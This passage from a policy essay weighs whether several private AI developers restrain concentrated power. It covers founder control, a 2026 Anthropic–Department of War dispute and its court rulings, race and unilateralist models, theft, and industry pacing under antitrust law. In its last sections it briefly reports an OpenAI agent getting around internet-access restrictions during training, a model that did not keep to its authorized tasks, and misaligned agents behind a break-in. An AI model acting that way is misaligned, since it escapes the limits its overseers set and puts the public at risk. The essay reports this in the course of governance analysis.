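AI companies have this kind of influence partly because they spend so much. Thierer praises their investment for boosting economic growth, but it would also make a government reluctant to upset them. The fall in share prices after the November elections was a warning of what restrictions might cost. The companies have less influence through jobs. Bostrom expects AGI companies to employ few people for their size, and thinks the public may blame them for putting others out of work.

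Bostrom's model would deliberately strengthen the position of business. He wants political and economic elites to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation. But a costly safety rule would also reduce the value of those shares, so their owners would have the same reason to oppose it. Senator Sanders's public fund has a similar problem, though its payments would go to everyone equally.

Mitchell, one of Lindblom's critics, tested his account in *Conspicuous Corporation* and found that companies lose many policy disputes despite their money and connections. Politicians can use subsidies or tax breaks to make a policy attractive to companies. Other groups, such as doctors, also need incentives to do their work. An article in *The Public Interest* describes a common pluralist view that business is one interest group among many and that its power rises and falls with public opinion and the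 economy.

Judging by these replies, business influence usually falls short of concentrated power, because legislatures and courts can still overrule companies. The replies are less reassuring if a few AI companies come to produce a large part of a country's income. But nationalization would not remove the problem, because a government that owned those companies would depend on their success even more directly.

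### Founders and shareholders

The privileged position of business matters more when one person controls the company. Bostrom notes that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta, even though anyone can buy shares in either company. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with ten votes each. If everyone else's shares carry one vote, a founder with ten-vote shares needs a little over 9% of the company to outvote all the other shareholders. Meta's other shareholders can sell their shares if they disagree with Zuckerberg, but they can't remove him.

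Anthropic's trust makes it a partial exception, though the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

A founder with secure control of a company can turn down a profitable but harmful product, or refuse a government's demands when other shareholders would rather give in. Bostrom describes a company giving up billions of dollars because it thinks its AI models might be conscious, a decision that would be hard to explain to stock market analysts. But the public would then depend on the founder's goodwill. Friedman called such goodwill "a frail recourse" when the state held all the power.

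Spreading shareholder votes more widely would not necessarily protect the public, because ordinary shareholders have no duty to anyone outside the company and are free to vote for whatever makes them the most money. They can lose only what they invested, while other people could lose far more in an AI disaster.

Public benefit corporations go only a little further. Their directors must balance profit against the company's public mission and the interests of the people it affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A foreign government could easily buy enough shares to bring such a case, but a person harmed by an AI model could not bring one without owning shares.

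Bostrom replies that AGI would affect shareholders' whole lives, so they would care about more than profit. The argument is strongest for a pension fund with investments across the economy, which would lose money if one AI company damaged all the others, and weaker for a founder whose fortune depends on a single company.

Another reply is that the law can protect the public without changing who owns the companies. A commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed to the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make developers pay heavily for near-disasters. Since the damages could exceed everything a company owns, the government might also require it to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the company and could charge more for dangerous work.

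Bostrom also doubts that insiders misuse their positions more in companies than elsewhere, since government officials and the heads of charities do it too. But voters or a legislature can often remove an official, whereas nobody inside a company can remove a founder who holds most of the votes and chooses the board. A law could require shares with extra votes to convert to ordinary shares after a fixed number of years. Shareholders could then dismiss a founder, and the company would remain privately owned.

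## Whether companies and governments can restrain each other

A mix of private and state-run developers is supposed to let companies refuse to help a government abuse its power, and let the government stop companies from abusing theirs. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) tested whether a company's refusal limits a government.

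### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The defence department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what happened next.

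In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

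Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, US agencies can buy Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine many of these purchases into a detailed record of someone's life.

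The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. So the two sides were arguing mostly about who should decide. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Supporters of public control could agree with Blanche because Amodei was not elected.

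Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

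Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google both supply the military and rent computing capacity to Anthropic, so Hegseth's announcement, read literally, could have cut off much of Anthropic's access to data centres.

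OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours. It later said that its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound much like the ones Anthropic had insisted on. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

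How the two companies' limits compare depends on how the contracts define those uses and who decides whether the department has broken the terms. If OpenAI's limits are as strict as Anthropic's, competition for the contract did not weaken them, and the department must have objected to something else about Anthropic. If OpenAI's limits are looser, the department got terms from OpenAI that Anthropic had refused.

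### Two courts

On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, had written a memo calling the company a "hostile party". On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. They never reached one, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. can review a designation under the second law.

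| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A provision on military procurement that dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| The court's view of the motive | Punishing public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department by 2–1, 25 September |

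Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against them permanently in August. She found that once the department had a model, Anthropic could not alter it, switch it off, or see how the department used it. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by all military contractors. But she left the department free to choose another supplier.

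The appeals court upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Two of the three judges held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and they reasoned that the department could not keep using old versions "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

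They also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, when lives depended on it. An Anthropic executive had already questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, though Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

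The majority's point about training was reasonable, but it alone doesn't explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. A customer cannot fully inspect what any developer has trained into a model, which is also why secret loyalties are so worrying. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. The government's appeal in the California case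 was also unresolved in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

As of December 2026, Anthropic is shut out of the Defense Department but not the rest of the government. A spokesperson confirmed in the autumn that the department had stopped using the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. At the start of December, Anthropic opened its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported.

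### The replacement problem

Hegseth's remark about other vendors points to a weakness in the case for having several developers. One willing rival is enough to expose an abuse, but a government can get around a refusal as long as any other capable developer agrees.

Suppose each developer has a 30% chance of exposing an abuse and a 70% chance of refusing an improper demand, and each decides independently. Adding developers would make it much more likely that at least one exposes an abuse, but also much more likely that the government finds one willing to comply.

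| Number of developers able to act | Chance that at least one exposes an abuse | Chance that all refuse a demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 76% | 24% |
| 8 | 94% | 6% |

The percentages are again only illustrative, and the 70% for a single developer is probably too high. A government with no other supplier would have a stronger reason to seize the company or force it to comply. It would also depend on one company's executives for an important military technology, which was Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic. With several suppliers, a government can switch to another one instead of using force, although Hegseth's department found another supplier and punished Anthropic anyway.

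One developer's refusal might also encourage others to refuse, or its punishment might frighten them into accepting. Four technology trade associations supported Anthropic in court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But associations of government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

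Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The replacement would be in a weaker position than Anthropic was, because it would already have seen the penalty.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, extends this worry to other industries. It asks whether a logistics company could be designated a supply chain risk for refusing to send employees into a war zone without enough protection.

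A refusal can still delay a government. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, about seven months after the February order. That could be enough time for courts, soldiers and the public to respond if a president wanted AI to help him stay in office after losing an election. It would make little difference to a president building a surveillance system over several years.

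The delay depends on how good the alternatives are. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". In April, two months after the president's ban, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on the first version of Mythos. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, had begun using it. Some participants in Anthropic's trial programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities in four months, though Anthropic has not disclosed how serious they were or how many have been fixed.

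A developer is much harder for a government to replace if it offers something no other developer can. But pluralism requires comparably capable developers, and the closer they are in capability, the more easily a government can switch between them. Measures that stop one company from dominating the others therefore also reduce each company's bargaining power against the state.

A company's ability to refuse a government also depends on whether it can afford the lost business. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the ban. Yet in November it completed a record share sale with the department's exclusion still in force. A company with many private customers could survive the exclusion, but a start-up that depended on defence contracts probably could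 not. The California injunction also helped Anthropic by blocking the wider boycott, so its survival does not show that a company could have withstood everything Hegseth announced.

A law that bound every supplier would solve much of the replacement problem. If Congress prohibited a use of AI, the government could not get around the ban simply by changing suppliers. Suppose there were a 50% chance that such a law would stop all four developers from complying with the government's request. The chance that the government failed to find a supplier would rise from 24% to 62% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24). Pressure common to all the developers would therefore make refusal more effective, although the same kind of pressure makes exposure less likely.

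### Legal means of compelling a developer

The US government has several ways to put pressure on a developer without owning it.

**The Defense Production Act** comes closest to letting the government command a company directly, but its regulations allow a company to reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could argue that a version of Claude retrained to accept new kinds of orders would be a different product. Its argument would be weaker for the version the department already used, because the disputed restrictions were only in the contract. Hegseth threatened to use the Act but never did, so no court has settled the matter.

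The Defense Production Act can also help a government check the developers. In 2023, President Biden used it in an executive order that required companies to report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

**Exclusion from contracts** can reach well beyond the government's own purchases. Under the 2018 law, contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in work for the department, report it, and stop if the department tells them to. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, whether this covers a contractor's ordinary office work will depend on the case. A contractor that uses Claude throughout its business might find it simpler to switch suppliers entirely.

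**Security clearances** determine who can do classified work. Courts have been reluctant to second-guess decisions about individual clearances since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, so a developer whose key staff lost theirs might have little recourse. Clearances also make it slightly harder for a government to replace a developer. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, so a government can switch quickly only to developers that already have one.

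Export rules let a government decide where a company may sell its chips or models. Companies can make large concessions to avoid being refused a licence. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for the licences.

Shares with special rights would give officials a veto inside the company, as the golden share in US Steel does. Its influence could be hard for outsiders to detect, because a board might drop a plan once it knew the government would object.

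A government doesn't have to use these powers if the threat is enough. It can also combine them with its influence over the cloud companies and investors that several developers share.

### Government limits on companies

Governments have much stronger tools for restraining companies than companies have for restraining governments. So far, though, the US government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Its promises of outside auditors and board committees are not legally enforceable, as NDTV Profit reported, although Trump called the accord "morally binding".

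The companies have an incentive to comply, because the president could use other powers against one that didn't. But enforcement then depends on his interest in the accord. He could overlook violations by a company that pleased him and punish one that criticized him. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, who could lose the work if they are too strict.

On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. One advantage of choosing an intelligence chief is that he can draw on people with clearances and technical knowledge. But intelligence agencies also buy advanced AI, so they may want the companies to be safe and controllable without wanting strict limits on what the government can do with the companies' models.

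The government's voluntary testing programme has a similar conflict of interest. Under a June 2026 executive order, the NSA runs the tests, according to Broadband Breakfast. The agency is well qualified to judge whether a model can break into computers, but it might also want to use the model for that purpose.

The FTC can demand internal documents and take companies to court. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. An investigation like this could uncover things that rivals never see. But the president has already dismissed FTC commissioners from the other party, so it could also become another way to punish a company for refusing a demand.

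Binding laws depend less on one official's goodwill. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine developers up to 3% of their annual worldwide revenue. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

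California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents to the state and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models, which is especially useful because rivals usually can't examine each other's unreleased models. The maximum fine is only $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, though bad publicity or a court order could cost far more.

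California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. Illinois regulates some of AI developers' customers. Since January 2026, its civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or job applicants.

State laws create more centers of power within one country. A president who wanted to protect a favored company would also have to stop state attorneys general from suing it. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them with a weaker national law.

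Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's reporting rules would have settled Anthropic's dispute. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's rules cover what developers do. A country could adopt strict rules for AI companies and still place few limits on its government's use of AI.

### Private companies under party control in China

China's leading AI developers are mostly private, and they compete fiercely. But the Chinese Communist Party can direct them without owning them, and a company that objects has no independent court to turn to.

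Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organizations, and the party's constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three party members. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Developers that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must submit them for security assessment, and their models' answers must uphold "core socialist values". These rules would apply to a new private developer from the start, so adding one would do little to limit the party's power.

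The state has also bought small stakes with special rights. In 2021, a state-backed investor acquired 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance, which created TikTok, also trains AI models. The stake gives officials more insight into the company than a 1% shareholder would normally have.

The case of Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, shows what can happen to a private owner who challenges the state. He criticized financial regulators in an October 2020 speech. Within two weeks, the authorities halted what would have been the largest initial public offering in history, that of his payments company, Ant Group. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023, and his voting power fell from more than 50% to about 6%. Regulators had legitimate concerns about Ant's lending, but the timing gave other founders a strong reason to stay quiet.

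Anthropic, by contrast, criticized its government, sued it, and won an injunction 17 days later. Both countries have private developers, but the outcomes differed because of the courts, the press and the legal protection available to an owner who refuses the government. If American courts became unwilling to protect such a company, the United States could lose much of the protection its private developers provide against concentrated power, even if it kept all of them.

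The party's control is incomplete. Chinese companies complained about draft rules for generative AI in 2023, and regulators softened the rules before they took effect. People abroad have also downloaded Chinese companies' open-weight models, and Beijing cannot take those copies back. Private developers can therefore influence policy and spread their technology, but they cannot safely refuse the party openly. German industry after 1933 raises the same question of how much private ownership can restrain a government without independent institutions.

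### What courts, legislatures and other countries add

Courts can stop a government from destroying a company that refuses to cooperate, but they usually can't make the government respect the refusal. Lin stated this in her March decision, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. She wrote that the department could choose whichever AI product it wanted, and that the court could not settle who should decide what military AI can safely do.

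Judges are also cautious during a war. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict. That caution is understandable, but a leader might also find it easiest to justify new powers during a war. The case was still unresolved in late November, after more than eight months, so a court might rule on a sudden seizure of power only after the seizure was complete.

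Legislatures can set limits that a single supplier can't. Permitting "all lawful uses" rules out only what the law prohibits, and no American statute bans autonomous weapons. The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it. Congress could turn that requirement into law, restrict purchases of Americans' data, or limit supply chain designations to suppliers with hostile intent. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, so some developers might welcome rules that prevented rivals from undercutting them.

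Trump could veto such a law. Congress would have a better chance of enacting the limits if it added them to the annual defence bill, which members of both parties usually want to pass. It overrode his veto of one such bill in January 2021. Congress also has to use the information it receives. Hegseth notified several committees when he designated Anthropic, as the older law requires, but his letters didn't explain what less drastic measures he had considered.

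Other countries can make it easier for an American developer to refuse US government demands. A developer with customers in Europe and Asia depends less on American contracts, and foreign regulators can investigate it even if the US government prefers not to. But other countries have little power over what the US government does with a model on its own computers. OpenAI has cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Germany, so some of the countries that might object to a misuse of American AI also rely on American companies. The US government could use export rules to threaten their access to American AI.

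## The risks that come with more developers

Having several developers lets them check one another, but they can also race, and a serious mistake by any of them could harm everyone. Merging them would end the race and leave fewer organizations able to make such a mistake. The main objection to pluralism is therefore that it reduces the danger of concentrated power but increases other dangers. The strength of this objection depends on how much danger each extra developer adds and whether anyone can reduce it without a merger.

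### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

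Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it (the chance that the AI is safe times the enmity), so it gains *dse*/µ. But its AI is also riskier in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *d*/*n*. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1.

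More teams mean less safety because a team that probably won't win has little to lose by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team's capability is public. The table applies their formulas with µ = 1, which means a team that drops every precaution gains enough to make up the largest possible gap in capability between teams.

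| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The comparisons between these chances of disaster are more useful than the figures themselves, which are not forecasts. The chances fall as µ rises and skill matters more relative to recklessness. Disaster is always least likely when capabilities are unknown. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety depends on the size of its lead, because it can take precautions without being overtaken only if the runner-up is well behind.

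Adding teams reduces the risk of disaster in one situation, when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

Frontier developers publish test scores and sell their models, so they are closer to the case where everyone's capability is public. In the model, a developer that led by as little as Anthropic led OpenAI in August, about three weeks, would take few precautions. This is a difficulty for pluralism, which requires developers with similar capabilities.

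The danger also depends on the enmity among teams. When capabilities are public, halving the enmity among five teams lowers the chance of disaster from 83% to 67%, as much as merging them into two teams would. Enmity depends partly on what the losers expect the winner to do. They will take great risks to avoid losing if they expect the winner to gain a decisive lead and rule over them, but losing is less terrible if they expect to stay in business and keep their rights. Protection against concentrated power could therefore also slow the race.

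The model cannot show whether a merger would be worthwhile, because it counts a safe AI as a success even if the winner uses it to become a dictator. It also leaves out regulators and assumes a single race with one finish.

A newer model, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, has two players and lets the harm from losing control exceed the value of winning. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, it has four possible results: both players pause, both race, both want to pause but each fears the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The more the winner stands to gain, the less room there is for an agreement both would keep.

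### The unilateralist's curse

A group of developers can cause harm even without racing each other. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered agents who want only the common good, each of whom can take an action that affects all the others. If each follows its own judgment, somebody acts more often than is best for the group, because the agent who most overestimates the benefits can act alone.

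Suppose a new kind of model would do great harm if anyone released it, and each developer that builds one has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one developer, the chance of a harmful release is 5%. With five that decide independently, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and with ten it is about 40%.

The true risk from five developers would probably lie between 5% and 23%, because they use similar tests and would sometimes make the same mistake. If they always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 5%, the same as for one developer.

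A shared decision would be much safer than either arrangement. If a release needed the approval of three of the five developers, and their errors were independent, the chance of a harmful release would be about 0.1%, far below the 5% for a single project. Separate judgments help when the developers pool them, but if any one developer can release a model alone, a single misjudgment is enough to cause harm. Pooling would help less with a hidden flaw that no developer's tests could find, and each extra developer that trains its own model adds another chance of such a flaw.

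A majority can also block something good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support a rule of conformity. Exposing an abuse is often a unilateral act, so a rule that stopped any developer from acting without the others' consent could keep abuses hidden. It would make more sense to require joint approval only for irreversible actions, such as publishing the parameters of a dangerous model.

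Developers can also correct for the unilateralist's curse individually. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* disputes the common belief that the curse affects any group whose members can act alone. A developer that knows four others have examined the same kind of model and held it back has a reason to doubt its optimism about releasing its own. But the others would have to tell it what they decided and why, and companies often treat that information as a trade secret.

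### Theft and misuse

A thief needs only one copy of a model. If each of five developers had a 20% chance of having its best model stolen over some period, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 67%. A single project would need very poor security to face a higher risk than that.

A single government project could well be better guarded than several companies. The government could put the project's computers in a few secure sites, vet everyone with access and pay for protection that no company could justify to its shareholders. But every hostile intelligence service would concentrate on the same target, and one disloyal employee could take everything, whereas a theft from one of five companies might yield only the third-best model. Hadshar and Davidson expected the security advantage of a single project to be modest.

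A project's design matters as much for security as the number of developers. A single project that sold its models to the public would have to run them in many data centres, and would lose part of the security advantage of being the only project. A company that kept its newest models on a few isolated machines could gain some of that advantage without merging with anyone.

Misuse depends on the least careful developer, since someone planning a crime can try another model after a refusal. If five developers each independently refused a dangerous request 90% of the time, someone who asked all five would get help 41% of the time. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they found that even models from the same company can differ in how readily they refuse. Open-weight models are even harder to control because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. Through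 these models, a dangerous capability could reach anyone about six months after it appears in the best closed model.

A single project would have one set of safeguards, but anyone who found a way around them could use that method everywhere. Outside filters also would not constrain the project's own managers.

Rival developers also help with defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argues that carefully built AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against careless or malicious ones. Hugging Face's investigation in July, for example, depended on a Chinese open-weight model. Extra developers therefore give both attackers and defenders more choice, and the outcome depends on which side benefits more from a given capability. An attacker with a biological weapon needs to succeed only once, while defenders need time to make and distribute vaccines, so extra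 developers look worse for biosecurity than for computer security.

### Racing and restraint in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The racing model would predict this. A company that stops alone gives up its position and may not make the world safer, since others continue. But if every leading company adopted the same condition, and their models stayed within a few weeks of each other, none of them would ever have to pause.

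More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies wrote in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer, a Google employee, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis.

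On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for slower progress, because AI was speeding up AI research and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that in six to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are good enough for researchers to learn from.

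His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

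Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but this overstates their agreement, because neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). The American and Chinese governments were less receptive. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

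Some companies had already slowed down on their own. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, and OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests.

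These pauses are evidence against the bleakest reading of the racing model, because companies stopped without any agreement and OpenAI stayed competitive. It released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, and Mowshowitz noted that the model matched Anthropic's best on Epoch AI's index. But the pauses lasted weeks, and they followed incidents that had embarrassed the companies and alarmed their own staff. A year-long pause, before anything had gone wrong, would be a much harder test.

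### What competition law allows

US competition law limits what rival developers can do together about the race. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge other agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harm.

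*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement among developers to slow down as a restriction on output. A safety motive would probably not protect the developers. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' society, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

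| What developers might do | Likely position under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Pause individually or admit outside evaluators | Lawful, since neither needs an agreement with rivals |
| Jointly ask Congress for a law that slows everyone | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| Share safety research and testing methods | Usually lawful if they keep it narrow and still set their own timetables |
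| Agree on tests a model must pass before further development | Uncertain |
| Agree to slow down together | Probably illegal without government authorization |

European law has a similar rule. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, illustrates it with a case against carmakers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. An agreement to slow down AI would have the opposite purpose, but the companies would still be agreeing not to use technology they had.

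The companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. US agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. A private lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating a slowdown, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (building barriers to keep newcomers out). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance. One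 expert mentioned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

They have good reason to be cautious about an exemption, and so does anyone who relies on rivals to expose abuses. Companies that meet regularly to decide how fast to move become less independent. The leaders could use an agreed pace to protect their position, and executives used to settling such matters privately might find it easier to keep quiet about one another's misconduct. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing down.

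A narrower permission would carry less risk. A government could review each agreement in advance, publish it and let it expire after a fixed period. US agencies can already tell companies whether they would challenge a planned agreement. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks existing antitrust law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

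### Slowing the race without a merger

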